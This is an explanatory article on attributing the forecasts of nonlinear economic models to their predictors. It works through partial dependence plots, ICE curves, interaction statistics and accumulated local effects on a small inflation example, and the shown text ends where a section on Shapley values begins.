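# Explaining the forecasts of nonlinear models: partial dependence plots, Shapley values and attributions built into estimation

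## What it means to ask which predictors drive a forecast

Economic forecasters now often use models, such as random forests and neural networks, whose shape comes from the data and not from a formula an economist wrote down beforehand. Such a model can forecast inflation twelve months ahead well, for example, without showing which of its input variables, or predictors, moved the forecast. An attribution is a number meant to measure how much of a forecast, or of a model's accuracy, is due to one predictor or a group of them.

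Decision makers want attributions for practical reasons. A central bank that expects high inflation because of oil prices has reason to act differently from one that expects the same inflation because of wages. Goulet Coulombe (2022), in *A Meditation on An Interpretable Machine Learning Workflow*, suggested that decision makers care more about the interpretation of a prediction than about the prediction itself.

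### Fitting a model and testing it

A regression forecasting model relates predictors that the forecaster can observe today to a target that nobody can observe until later. Madeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2019), in *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment*, write the relation for US inflation as

$$\pi_{t+h} = G_h(x_t) + u_{t+h}$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of predictor values in month $t$, $\pi_{t+h}$ is inflation $h$ months later, and $u_{t+h}$ is the part of inflation that the predictors cannot account for. The forecaster does not know the function $G_h$ and estimates it by choosing a function whose output is close to past outcomes. Applying the estimated function to today's predictors gives the forecast. Each horizon $h$ has its own function, so the drivers of a one-month forecast can differ from those of a twelve-month forecast.

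The dates used to fit a model are in-sample, and all others are out-of-sample. A close in-sample fit is weak evidence that a model forecasts well, since a flexible enough function can reproduce the past, noise included. Madeiros and colleagues therefore forecast every month from 1990 to 2015 using only a window of earlier months, about 350 of them for the forecasts of the 1990s, and re-estimated the function as the window moved forward. Machine-learning models cut the mean squared error by as much as 30 percent against simple benchmarks, and a random forest did best. Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, object that researchers usually compute attributions in-sample, where a predictor can receive a high attribution because it helps fit past data, even if it doesn't help to forecast.

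### Reading a linear equation, and why other models are harder

In a linear model the forecast is a constant plus each predictor times its coefficient:

$$\hat y = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n$$

Subtracting the average forecast from both sides removes the constant and leaves

$$\hat y - \text{average forecast} = b_1(x_1-\bar x_1) + \dots + b_n(x_n-\bar x_n)$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the mean of predictor $j$. Each term on the right is the contribution of one predictor: its coefficient times its deviation from its mean.

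The Phillips curve is the idea that low unemployment pushes inflation up. Agyekum and Obese estimate a version with two predictors, current inflation and the gap between the unemployment rate and its average over the previous five years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coefficients are 0.6 and −0.4, the means are 3 and 0, and the average forecast is 3. If inflation is now 5 percent and unemployment is one point below its five-year average, current inflation contributes 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the unemployment gap contributes −0.4 × −1 = 0.4. The forecast is the average plus these two contributions, or 4.6. The unemployment gap would contribute the same 0.4 whether inflation were 1 percent or 10 percent. For this reason, García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series*, describe linear models as inherently transparent.

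A regression tree sorts past dates into groups by a series of splits (unemployment below 5 percent or not, then past inflation above 3 percent or not). Its forecast for a new date is the average outcome of the past dates in the same group, so it has no coefficients. A random forest averages many such trees. Medeiros and colleagues grow 500, each on a random resample of the past months, with a random third of the predictors available at each split, and stop splitting when groups are down to about five months. With 350 months, that gives roughly seventy groups per tree and tens of thousands in the forest. Boosting also combines trees but grows them in sequence, fitting each one to the errors that remain after the previous ones. A neural network forms weighted sums of the predictors, applies a nonlinear function to each sum, and repeats the operation on the results.

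A forecaster can print every split and weight in these models. But one predictor may appear in thousands of places, and its effect in each place depends on the values of the other predictors, so no single number in the printout summarizes its effect as a coefficient does in a linear regression. Attolico (2025), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Macroeconomic and Financial Nowcasting*, calls the result an "explainability debt", which the forecaster has to address with separate tools.

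Researchers disagree about whether nonlinear models forecast well enough to justify the work of explaining them. Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020), in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, concluded that nonlinearity is the main source of machine learning's gains, above all in times of uncertainty, financial stress and collapsing house prices. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, forecast the whole range of possible outcomes rather than one number. They found that nonlinearity added little and that shrinkage, which pulls coefficients towards zero, was essential. Medeiros and colleagues tried to separate the gains from nonlinearity and from the choice of predictors. They gave a linear equation the predictors that a random forest had picked, and gave a random forest the predictors that a linear method had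 picked. Both hybrids beat the full forest one month ahead and lost to it at longer horizons, which suggests that both sources matter. A forecaster who finds no out-of-sample gain from a nonlinear model can use the linear one and explain the forecast from its terms.

### Additive models, interactions and a small example

A nonlinear model can still be easy to interpret if it is additive, meaning that its forecast is a sum of functions that each use one predictor or a separate group of predictors. These functions can have any shape. For example, unemployment might have no effect on the inflation forecast above 5 percent and a strong effect below it. Its contribution would still be the value of its own function minus that function's average, regardless of the other predictors' values.

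Interactions make it harder to say which predictors drive a forecast. An interaction is the part of a forecast that depends jointly on two or more predictors and that no sum of separate effects can reproduce. Economists have reasons to expect interactions. Medeiros and colleagues point out, for instance, that the relationship between inflation and employment depends on the amount of slack in the economy.

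The smallest model that shows the problem has two predictors:

$$f = 2 + e + 0.5g + 0.5eg$$

The forecast $f$ is inflation in percent. The predictor $e$ measures inflation expectations, meaning the price rises that households and firms anticipate, and $g$ measures labour-market tightness, meaning how hard it is for employers to find workers. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so a value of 2 is two standard deviations above normal. If the two are uncorrelated, the average forecast is 2. (With a correlation of $\rho$ it is $2 + 0.5\rho$, because the product $eg$ then averages $\rho$.)

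Because of the last term, the interaction, one extra unit of $e$ raises the forecast by $1 + 0.5g$. That is 1 point in a normal labour market ($g = 0$), 2 points when $g = 2$ and nothing when $g = -2$. Expectations matter more when the labour market is tight because workers who expect higher prices can then get higher wages to match.

No additive model could do the same. With both predictors at 0, the forecast is 2. Raising $e$ alone to 2 gives 4, and raising $g$ alone to 2 gives 3. In an additive model, these increases of 2 and 1 would give a forecast of 5 when both predictors are at 2. The actual forecast is 2 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 7, and the extra 2 points come from the interaction between $e$ and $g$.

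### Three questions that sound alike

Asking which predictors drive a forecast can mean asking what shape the forecast traces as one predictor moves through its range. In the small model, the forecast is a straight line in $e$ whose slope depends on $g$, so each state of the labour market has its own line. Getting a single curve requires averaging over these lines, as a partial dependence plot does.

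It can also be a question about one date, such as why the forecast was 7 when the average is 2. Two of the five points come from $e$ on its own and one from $g$ on its own. The other two come from the product, and the equation doesn't determine how to divide them between $e$ and $g$. The usual rule is the Shapley value, which game theorists devised for sharing a joint gain among players. *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026) uses a neural network to estimate the trend in US inflation, and splits each month's change in the trend among nine groups of indicators. The nine numbers add up to that change, minus the change the network would produce with all indicators at their medians.

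The question can also be about accuracy, which depends on the actual outcome as well as the model's equation. Suppose inflation turned out to be 4. The forecast of 7 missed by 3 points, but without the interaction it would have been 5 and missed by 1, so the two points the interaction added made the forecast worse. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) measures how groups of variables built from individual prices affect accuracy. It compares the forecast errors with those of a benchmark that lacks the price data, and gives a group a positive score if it lowers the errors on average and a negative score if it raises them.

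Published rankings use "importance" to mean both the size of a predictor's contributions and how much it helps make the forecast accurate. *An Interpretable Machine Learning Workflow with an Application to Economic Forecasting* (2023), which forecasts US unemployment one year ahead, first compares the accuracy of the models, then ranks the predictors, and finally applies statistical tests to the Shapley values.

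For any of the three, attributions can be post-hoc or built-in. A post-hoc attribution comes from a model that is already fitted. The analyst changes the model's inputs and records how the output changes. This works for any model, and partial dependence plots and Shapley values are both examples. A built-in attribution is part of the fitted equation, such as a term in a sum. Linear regression is the simplest case, according to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online handbook on interpretable machine learning. Building attributions in limits the algorithm to models of a readable form, though that form need not be linear. Buckmann and Potjagailo, in *Infusing economically motivated structure into machine learning methods*, describe an architecture that keeps blocks of predictors separate so that the analyst can read off what each block contributes, and researchers have built neural networks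 and forests with readable parts in similar ways.

### The data, and why they make attribution hard

Many of these studies use the same two public collections of US data. *FRED-MD* (McCracken and Ng, 2015) introduced a set of 134 monthly series from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, so that researchers could compare methods on a common dataset. It omits GDP, which is quarterly, so *FRED-QD* (McCracken and Ng, 2021) added 248 quarterly series starting in 1959. The contents change slightly as agencies discontinue series. For the April 2026 files, the documentation of the macroforecast forecasting package lists 126 series over 807 months (macroforecast's *FRED-MD*) and 245 series over 269 quarters (macroforecast's *FRED-QD*).

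| | FRED-MD | FRED-QD |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | monthly | quarterly |
| Series | 126 | 245 |
| Dates | 807 | 269 |
| Groups | 8 | 14 |
| Includes GDP | no | yes |

Each series in FRED-MD comes with a recommended transformation, which affects how an attribution should be read. For all twenty price series, it is the change in the monthly inflation rate. Credit assigned to "consumer prices" then reflects inflation speeding up or slowing down, not inflation being high.

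The quarterly panel has 245 series and 269 dates. Forecasters usually include several past values of each series, and four values of each make 980 predictors. Medeiros and colleagues had 508 potential predictors for their windows of about 350 months. When predictors outnumber dates, many linear equations fit the past perfectly, and each gives the predictors different contributions. Forecasters need shrinkage or some other restriction to select one equation, so the attributions depend on the restriction they choose. The data also contain few of the episodes that forecasters care about most. The United States had nine recessions between 1960 and 2020.

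The series also move together. McCracken and Ng found that eight common factors, artificial series that summarise the shared movements, account for 48 percent of the variation in the monthly panel. Suppose two predictors always take the same value. The equations $0.6x_1$, $0.3x_1 + 0.3x_2$ and $0.9x_1 - 0.3x_2$ then give identical forecasts, yet $x_2$ contributes nothing to the first, $0.3x_2$ to the second and $-0.3x_2$ to the third. Real series are not exact copies, but Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2024), in *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts*, consider a coefficient nearly meaningless even in a linear regression once there are 150 cross-correlated variables. They add that rankings from these panels tend to give each of many predictors a small share of the credit, with wide uncertainty around each share.

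Agyekum and Obese found something similar when they fitted the same random forest to the data as first published and to the final, revised figures. On the revised data, inflation in the PCE index, the Federal Reserve's preferred price measure, was the most important of nine predictors, with an average absolute contribution of 0.78 percentage points. On the data as first published, its contribution fell to 0.04, while that of current inflation in the consumer price index (CPI) rose from 0.22 to 0.83. Accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that the model's reliance on the PCE index is largely a product of hindsight. It also looks like importance shifted between two measures of nearly the same thing. Their PCE figures need some caution, because they report revisions to annual PCE inflation of up to 11 points. These are too large to reflect new information about prices, and a change in the index's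 base year seems a likelier cause.

Different models fitted to the same data can also rely on different predictors. In the comparison by Medeiros and colleagues, a ridge regression (a linear model with shrinkage) gave most weight to past inflation, prices and employment, while the random forest relied most on detailed price series, interest and exchange rates, employment and housing. An attribution describes one fitted model, and another model with similar accuracy may have different drivers.

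A common remedy is to attribute the forecast to groups of series instead of single series, so that it no longer matters which of two price indices in a group the model uses. The groups that come with FRED-MD are a natural starting point, but series in different groups are also correlated. For example, the strongest of the eight factors moves industrial production and employment together, and the database puts them in different groups.

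## Drawing and reading a partial dependence plot

A partial dependence plot shows how a nonlinear model's forecast changes as one predictor moves from low values to high ones. Jerome Friedman introduced it in 2001, in an article on gradient boosting, and Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, describes it as the most popular way to show this. The curve describes the fitted equation. Whether the economy would respond in the same way if someone changed the predictor is a separate, causal question.

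### Building the curve

Call the predictor of interest $x_j$ and all the others together $x_{-j}$. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, restate Friedman's definition, which for a single predictor is

$$PD_j(v) = E\left[f(v, X_{-j})\right]$$

The average runs over the overall distribution of the other predictors, whatever the value $v$. It ignores the fact that some of their values rarely or never occur together with $v$, and most of the difficulties later in this section come from there. With $n$ rows of data, the estimate is

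$$\widehat{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat f(v, x_{i,-j})$$

In a forecasting panel, a row is one past month or quarter. The forecaster proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a grid of values for the predictor, for example 20 of them.
2. Write the first grid value into the predictor's column in every row, and leave the other columns alone.
3. Run the fitted model on all the altered rows and average the forecasts. This average is one point on the curve.
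4. Do the same for the other grid values and join the points.

We illustrate the arithmetic with the small model from the previous section, $f = 2 + e + 0.5g + 0.5eg$. In each of three months that differ in labour-market tightness $g$, we overwrite inflation expectations $e$ first with 0 and then with 2.

| Month | $g$ | Forecast with $e=0$ | Forecast with $e=2$ | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
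| B | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Average | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The bottom row holds two points of the partial dependence plot, which for this model is the line $2 + e$.

Holding the other predictors at their means takes less computation than averaging over them, but it gives the same curve here only because the forecast is linear in $g$. If the last term were $0.5eg^2$, the line with $g$ held at its mean of 0 would have slope 1, while the partial dependence would have slope 1.5, because $g^2$ averages 1.

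The grid can be evenly spaced, a random sample of the observed values, or a set of their quantiles. Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues (2024) note in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* that random samples and quantiles roughly preserve the predictor's own distribution and so avoid unrealistic values when there are outliers. If one pandemic month in a macroeconomic series lies twenty standard deviations from the rest, an evenly spaced grid puts most of its points in a range with no data.

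A partial dependence plot for one predictor, with 20 grid values and 500 rows, takes 10,000 forecasts. Plotting all 122 predictors, about the number of series in FRED-MD, takes 1.22 million. A forecaster who re-estimates the model every month for 26 years, as Medeiros and colleagues did, would need about 381 million forecasts to plot every predictor for every estimated model at one horizon. A two-way plot overwrites two predictors at once and draws a surface, so a 20 by 20 grid takes 200,000 forecasts per pair. The 122 predictors form 7,381 pairs, so plotting them all for one model takes about 1.5 billion forecasts.

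The forecaster also has to choose which rows to average over. Agyekum and Obese object that in-sample attributions can give a predictor credit for fitting past noise. That objection has less force here, because a partial dependence plot never uses the actual outcomes. Overfitting still distorts the fitted function, but that function is the same whichever rows are used. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, compared the options in simulations where they knew the true curve. Rows the model has not seen are better in theory, but the bias from using the training rows was negligible, and the larger number of training rows mattered more. Averaging curves from several cross-validation fits, each leaving out a different part of the data, also helped, especially for models that overfit. Their theory assumes independent rows from a single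 distribution. Quarters of economic data are not independent and may not come from one distribution, so a gap between curves from early and late rows may mean that the economy changed.

### What the curve recovers and what it averages away

For an additive model, partial dependence returns exactly what the forecaster would want. Write the forecast as $f_j(x_j)$ plus a remainder that does not involve $x_j$. Averaging over the other predictors leaves $f_j(v)$ untouched and turns the remainder into a constant:

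$$PD_j(v) = f_j(v) + C$$

This holds whatever the correlation between the predictors. *Hybrid additive modeling with partial dependence for supervised regression* (2023) uses this property in estimation. It fits a flexible model to all the predictors, computes the partial dependence on one group, and then fits that group's component to the resulting curve. Apley adds that if the forecast is a product of a function of $x_j$ and a function of the others, the plot recovers the shape of the first up to a multiplying constant. That constant can be zero. For example, if $f = x_1x_2$ and both predictors have mean zero, both partial dependence plots are flat even though the forecast depends on both predictors.

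The small model lies between these cases. Its plot for $e$ has slope 1, which is right for month B but wrong for A and C. The plot does not show this, because the additive model $2 + e + 0.5g$ has the same partial dependence plots for $e$ and $g$.

Goldstein and colleagues constructed an example in which the average misleads. They drew 1,000 observations in which the effect of $x_2$ on the outcome is −5 when $x_3$ is negative and +5 when it is positive, and fitted a boosted tree model. The partial dependence plot for $x_2$ was nearly flat. A reader would conclude from it that $x_2$ hardly matters, although a scatter plot of the raw data clearly shows that it does.

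### One curve for each row

Their remedy is to draw a separate line for each row, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. In the table above, each month has one ICE curve with slope $1 + 0.5g$, and the partial dependence plot is the average of these lines. ICE curves require no extra forecasts, because the 10,000 forecasts used for one partial dependence plot already make up 500 ICE curves.

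If the model has no interaction involving the predictor, its ICE curves are parallel, so curves that differ in shape show an interaction. Differences in level can hide differences in shape, so Goldstein and colleagues subtract from each curve its value at one end of the range, which makes all the curves start at zero. They also plot each curve's slope, which in the small model would be a flat line at height $1 + 0.5g$. The spread of these lines would measure how much the effect of expectations depends on the labour market. Colouring the curves by a second predictor can show whether that predictor is responsible for the interaction.

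Their example uses data from a depression trial in which 156 patients received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The partial dependence plot for the treatment was flat, so on average the model's forecasts did not differ between the two treatments. But the centred ICE curves ran from about −3 to +3 points on the Hamilton depression scale, a spread of almost a fifth of the observed range. The model forecast better results with cognitive therapy for married patients and with paroxetine for unmarried ones. In macroeconomic data each row is a date, so a forecaster can check whether the steep curves come from, for instance, the 1970s or recessions.

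Curves that cross show an interaction in the fitted model, but the interaction may only reflect noise in the data. Goldstein and colleagues propose a visual test. The analyst fits an additive model to the data and makes 19 artificial datasets by adding its reshuffled errors back to its fitted values, so the artificial datasets contain no interaction with the predictor. The analyst then refits the original algorithm to each dataset and draws its ICE plot. If someone can pick out the real plot among the 20, the interaction is significant at the 5 percent level. The depression plot stood out clearly, but the evidence was only modest in a second example, on the acidity of white wine. A forecaster would have to adapt the reshuffling, because twelve-month forecasts made in neighbouring months cover overlapping periods and their errors are correlated. Moving whole blocks of consecutive errors would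 keep that pattern.

### A number for the strength of an interaction

With 7,381 pairs of predictors, nobody can inspect every surface. Friedman and Bogdan Popescu proposed a statistic, usually called $H$, that compares the two-way partial dependence of a pair with the sum of the two one-way curves. With every function centred to average zero over the data, it is

$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_i \left[PD_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik}) - PD_j(x_{ij}) - PD_k(x_{ik})\right]^2}{\sum_i PD_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik})^2}$$

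The numerator is the part of the joint effect that separate curves miss. If the two predictors do not interact, the statistic is zero.

In the small model with uncorrelated predictors, the two-way function is the forecast minus its average, $e + 0.5g + 0.5eg$, and the one-way functions are $e$ and $0.5g$. Subtracting the one-way functions leaves $0.5eg$, which has variance 0.25. The two-way function has variance $1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5$, so $H^2 = 0.25/1.5 = 1/6$, meaning that one sixth of the joint variation comes from the interaction.

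Because the statistic is a share, ranking pairs by it can mislead. If the coefficient on $e$ were 0.1 instead of 1, the interaction would be just as large, but $H^2$ would rise from 0.17 to 0.49 because the denominator would shrink. Two predictors that barely matter can therefore rank first. The statistic also takes a lot of computation. The formula evaluates the two-way function at every row's own pair of values, so 500 rows require 250,000 forecasts per pair of predictors, more than the 20 by 20 surface needs. In practice a forecaster would compute it on a sample of rows and for a short list of pairs. Langbein and colleagues extend the statistic to models of survival times, where the interaction can also change with time.

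### Correlated predictors and rows that never occur

So far $e$ and $g$ have been uncorrelated. Suppose now that their correlation is 0.8 and that both are normally distributed. When $e = 2$, tightness is then 1.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. A month with $e = 2$ and $g = -2$ lies six of these standard deviations below the average, so it will almost never occur. The partial dependence plot still uses such combinations, because the analyst computes the point at $e = 2$ by writing 2 into every row, including those with slack labour markets. In about 42 percent of the altered rows, $g$ is more than three of these standard deviations from 1.6.

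The same problem is more obvious in other fields. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born, which appear when an analyst shuffles one column of a dataset. *ggRandomForests* (2016), which describes a software package for random forests, notes that a partial dependence plot for body mass index changes the index but leaves height and weight as they were. In the macroeconomic panel, the equivalent is a row that combines the employment growth of a boom with the industrial production of a deep recession.

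In the small model such rows do no harm, because the equation is known to hold everywhere. An estimated model has no data to constrain it there, so its predictions for those rows depend on the algorithm. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), in *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, made this their main argument against methods that alter one column and re-run the model. The paper's 2019 preprint simulates datasets of 200 rows and ten predictors, once with all the predictors independent and once with a correlation parameter of 0.9 between the first two. Those two have equal effects on the outcome in both versions, but rankings from altered columns gave them more importance when they were correlated. Measures that fit a new model after altering or removing a predictor gave correlated predictors less importance.

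A smaller experiment in the preprint shows why. The outcome depends only on $x_1$, but $x_2$ is strongly correlated with $x_1$. A random forest cannot always tell them apart, so some trees split on $x_2$. This makes little difference where there are data. In the empty corners, such as where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low, each tree uses the nearest group of observations, which may be near in $x_1$ or in $x_2$. The average over trees therefore changes with $x_2$, and the plot for $x_2$ overstates its influence. Neural networks failed differently. One hundred networks fitted to such data agreed closely where there were observations but varied widely elsewhere, so a plot from any single network can contain swings that another network would not reproduce. For both algorithms, the ICE curves followed the true relationship reasonably well where there were data but could depart from it strongly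 elsewhere.

Apley reports a similar test with 200 points scattered tightly around the line $x_2 = x_1$, where the true outcome is $x_1 + x_2^2$. A regression tree fitted these data closely, but its partial dependence plot for $x_1$ was far too high at low values because it averaged in forecasts for low $x_1$ with high $x_2$. Apley then fitted a small neural network to each of 50 simulated datasets, and many of the resulting plots were too inaccurate to be useful.

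How much extrapolation distorts a partial dependence plot depends on the data. Apley's example with real data used a boosted tree model to predict which Americans earned more than $50,000 in 1994, with 30,162 people and only 12 predictors. The partial dependence plots were nearly identical to those from a method that avoids extrapolation. A panel with 269 quarters and 245 series that share a few common factors is much closer to the simulations in which the plots failed.

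A simple precaution is to mark the observed value of the predictor on each ICE curve, as Goldstein and colleagues do. In the wine data, the forecast score for low-alcohol wines fell as pH increased and then began to rise, but there were no observations where it rose. In a preprint, Hooker and colleagues draw each curve as a solid line only where the data are dense. They warn against averaging just the solid stretches, since this would credit $x_1$ with changes due to $x_2$. This method also requires an estimate of which combinations of predictor values are plausible. Hooker and colleagues knew this in their simulation, but it would be hard to estimate for a forecaster with hundreds of series.

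### Conditional means and accumulated local effects

The obvious way to stay near the data is to average only over rows whose own value of the predictor is close to $v$. The result is a plot of conditional means,

$$M_j(v) = E\left[f(X_j, X_{-j}) \mid X_j = v\right]$$

In the small model with correlation 0.8, the average of $g$ given $e$ is $0.8e$, so the conditional mean is $2 + 1.4e + 0.4e^2$. Between $e = 0$ and $e = 2$ it rises by 4.4, more than twice as much as the partial dependence plot. The conditional mean uses only realistic rows, but it mixes the effect of expectations with that of the tighter labour market that usually accompanies them. Even a forecast that ignored $e$, such as $0.5g$, would have a conditional mean that rises by 0.4 per unit of $e$. Apley compares this to omitted-variable bias in regression, where the coefficient on an included variable picks up the effect of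 a correlated variable that was left out.

Accumulated local effects (ALE), which Apley proposed in the 2016 preprint and published with Jingyu Zhu in 2020, keep the realistic rows and remove the borrowed effect. The method works with changes in the forecast instead of levels. At each value $z$ of the predictor, it takes the slope of the forecast with respect to that predictor alone, averages the slope over the rows that occur near $z$, and adds up the averages from the bottom of the range to $v$:

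$$ALE_j(v) = \int_{z_0}^{v} E\left[\frac{\partial f(X_j, X_{-j})}{\partial x_j} \,\middle|\, X_j = z\right] dz - \text{constant}$$

The constant makes the curve average zero over the data. Trees have no slopes, since their forecasts move in jumps, so the estimate uses differences over short intervals. The analyst cuts the range of the predictor into $K$ intervals with end points $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_K$, usually at quantiles so that each holds about the same number of rows. For every row in an interval, the model forecasts twice, once with the predictor at the upper end and once at the lower end, and the analyst records the difference. Averaging within intervals and summing over them gives the curve before centring:

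$$\sum_{k=1}^{k(v)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \text{ in interval } k} \left[\hat f(z_k, x_{i,-j}) - \hat f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,-j})\right]$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of rows in interval $k$, and $k(v)$ is the interval that contains $v$.

Suppose three months have expectations between 1 and 1.5, and values of $g$ of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4. Moving $e$ from 1 to 1.5 raises their forecasts by 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85. The ALE curve therefore rises by their average, 0.75, over this interval. The partial dependence plot rises by only 0.5, because it also averages over months with slack labour markets. The effect of $g$ itself cancels in the ALE curve, because each difference is between two forecasts for the same month.

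At each point $e = z$ in the range, the local slope averages $1 + 0.4z$, and integrating this slope from 0 gives the curve $e + 0.2e^2$. The table compares the three curves, with the ALE curve shifted up so that all three equal 2 at $e = 0$.

| Curve for $e$ | Equation | Change from $e=0$ to $e=2$ | Change from $e=0$ to $e=-2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | $2 + e$ | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Conditional mean | $2 + 1.4e + 0.4e^2$ | +4.4 | −1.2 |
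| ALE | $2 + e + 0.2e^2$ | +2.8 | −1.2 |

All three are correct, but they answer different questions. The conditional mean gives the model's typical forecast in months when expectations are at a given level. It describes past forecasts but does not show what drove them. Partial dependence gives the average forecast if expectations were set to a given value in every month, however implausible that value is alongside the month's other predictors. ALE gives the part of the change in the typical forecast that comes through $e$ itself. The typical forecast rises by 4.4 points between $e = 0$ and $e = 2$, of which 2.8 come through expectations and 1.6 through the labour market tightening alongside them.

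ALE also takes less computation than partial dependence. It needs two forecasts per row however fine the intervals are, so 500 rows take 1,000 forecasts instead of the 10,000 needed for partial dependence. A second-order ALE surface for a pair of predictors takes 2,000 instead of 200,000. In the income example, one ALE curve took about 9 seconds on a laptop and one partial dependence plot about 9 minutes. The ALE interaction surface took 15 seconds, even with a finer grid, and the partial dependence surface took 35 minutes.

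### What ALE leaves unresolved

ALE and partial dependence both recover the correct component of an additive model. When predictors interact, the ALE curve depends on the correlation between them as well as on the model. In the small model, every ICE curve for $e$ is a straight line, but the ALE curve bends because months with high expectations tend to have tight labour markets, where expectations have a larger effect on the forecast. The bend would disappear if the correlation were zero and the model stayed the same.

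The rise of 2.8 also doesn't describe what would happen to a typical month. A month at $e = 0$ usually has $g = 0$, and raising its expectations to 2 lifts the forecast by 2. A typical month at $e = 2$ has $g = 1.6$, and lowering its expectations to 0 cuts the forecast by 3.6. The ALE figure is the average of these two effects, built up from different months between $e = 0$ and $e = 2$. The curve is reliable for small moves near the data, but over a long stretch it doesn't show how the forecast for any particular date would respond, though people tend to read it that way.

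Apley gives the example $f = x_1x_2$, where the predictors have correlation $\rho$. The partial dependence plot for $x_1$ is flat, while the ALE curve is the parabola $\rho(x_1^2 - 1)/2$ (the preprint omits the factor of one half). Apley thinks it is unclear whether either main effect means much when the interaction is so strong, and advises looking at the interaction as well. Second-order ALE surfaces show the interaction, but they are easy to misread because they exclude the main effects of the two predictors. In the income example, raising weekly hours from 35 to 80 lowers the interaction surface by 0.5 for 75-year-olds, but their forecast log-odds of a high income rise by about 0.6 when the main effect of hours is included.

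*Dataset* (2024) also lists practical drawbacks of ALE. The result can change with the intervals, there is no ideal number of them, and ICE curves cannot be used to check how much the effect varies between rows. Small samples make the choice of intervals harder. Heiß and colleagues found that ALE is particularly sensitive to the number of rows, because each step of the curve averages over only one interval. Splitting 269 quarters into 20 intervals leaves 13 or 14 quarters in each, so a single unusual episode can change the slope of a whole step. With fewer intervals, each difference spans a wider range, which brings back some of the extrapolation that ALE is meant to avoid.

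Some analysts use the curves to compute shares of the forecast's variance, but correlation complicates this too. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) computes such shares and treats them as relative measures, because ALE components can be correlated. In the small model at correlation 0.8, the forecast has variance 2.46, but the variances of the ALE components add up to only 1.44 (1.08 for $e$, 0.33 for $g$ and 0.03 for the interaction). The remaining 41 percent comes from covariance between the components, so it belongs to no single one. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) develops a ranking from ALE partly because measures that ignore the correlation and measures that condition on it often give drastically different results.

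Partial dependence and ALE are both easy to compute for a handful of predictors, so it is sensible to draw both. *TWICE* (2026), a study of wages, does so because its predictors are correlated, as few young workers have been in their jobs for long. When the two curves agree, as in the income data, the forecaster need not worry about correlation for that predictor. Disagreement is harder to interpret. The model may behave oddly in regions without data, but an interaction between correlated predictors can also separate the curves, and it alone produces the gap of 0.8 in the small model. ICE curves help to tell these causes apart, because this kind of interaction is visible within the range of the data.

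### Lags, averages and many small effects

In forecasting models, unlike cross-sectional models of wages or wines, the same series usually enters several times. Goulet Coulombe (2022), in *A Neural Phillips Curve and a Deep Output Gap*, gives a neural network four lags of each series and three moving averages, over two, four and eight quarters. A partial dependence plot for the four-quarter average of inflation might set that average to 8 percent while leaving the quarterly values at 2 percent, a combination that no history of inflation could produce. ALE makes smaller changes, so its rows are less unrealistic, but it still changes the average without changing the quarters that make it up.

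Separate plots for each lag can mislead even when the model is linear. If a forecast of quarterly inflation contains $1.4x_t - 0.5x_{t-1}$, the plot for the current value rises steeply and the plot for the previous value falls, as if high inflation last quarter lowered the forecast. But the expression equals $0.9x_t + 0.5(x_t - x_{t-1})$, so the model responds to the level of inflation and to its latest change. If inflation is one point higher in both quarters, the forecast rises by 0.9. In *MMWSTM-ADRAN+* (2025), a model of daily temperatures, the forecast for tomorrow rises almost linearly with yesterday's smoothed maximum and falls slightly with the temperature anomaly of two days ago. The paper suggests that temperatures may be returning to normal after a spike. The falling curve could equally be the negative term in a response to recent warming, and separate plots are not enough to distinguish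 the two explanations.

Lags and averages of the same series should move together, so the forecaster has to choose a scenario. Raising only the latest quarter by 4 points raises the two-quarter average by 2, the four-quarter average by 1 and the eight-quarter average by 0.5, assuming that the averages end in that quarter. Raising all of the past eight quarters by 4 points raises every lag and every average by 4. The first scenario is a one-off shock and the second is a lasting change in inflation, and a model may respond to them very differently. A plot for "inflation" should be labeled with the scenario it shows.

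Another problem, Goulet Coulombe remarks, is that deep networks tend to rely a little on each of many inputs, which leaves partial dependence plots "rather inconclusive". Suppose that a forecast rises by 0.01 points for each standard deviation increase in each of 100 price series. The plot for any one series rises by only 0.02 points between one standard deviation below the mean and one above, which is easy to miss, but raising all 100 series by one standard deviation adds a full point to the forecast. ALE has the same weakness because it also moves one predictor at a time.

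Here again the forecaster can move a whole group, for example by shifting every price series in every row by the same number of its own standard deviations. This preserves the differences between the series within the group, so the altered rows look more plausible than those with a single price out of line. It still breaks the link with series outside the group, such as wages and interest rates. The resulting curve also covers only one direction of movement. If a network responds to the gap between energy prices and other prices, the curve would show little of that response, because all the prices rise together.

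## Splitting one forecast with Shapley values

A partial dependence plot covers the whole range of a predictor, but a forecaster often has to explain a single forecast. In the small model, when expectations $e$ and tightness $g$ are both 2, the forecast is 7 percent and the average forecast is 2 percent. Shapley values divide the 5-point difference between the two predictors.

### Dividing a joint gain

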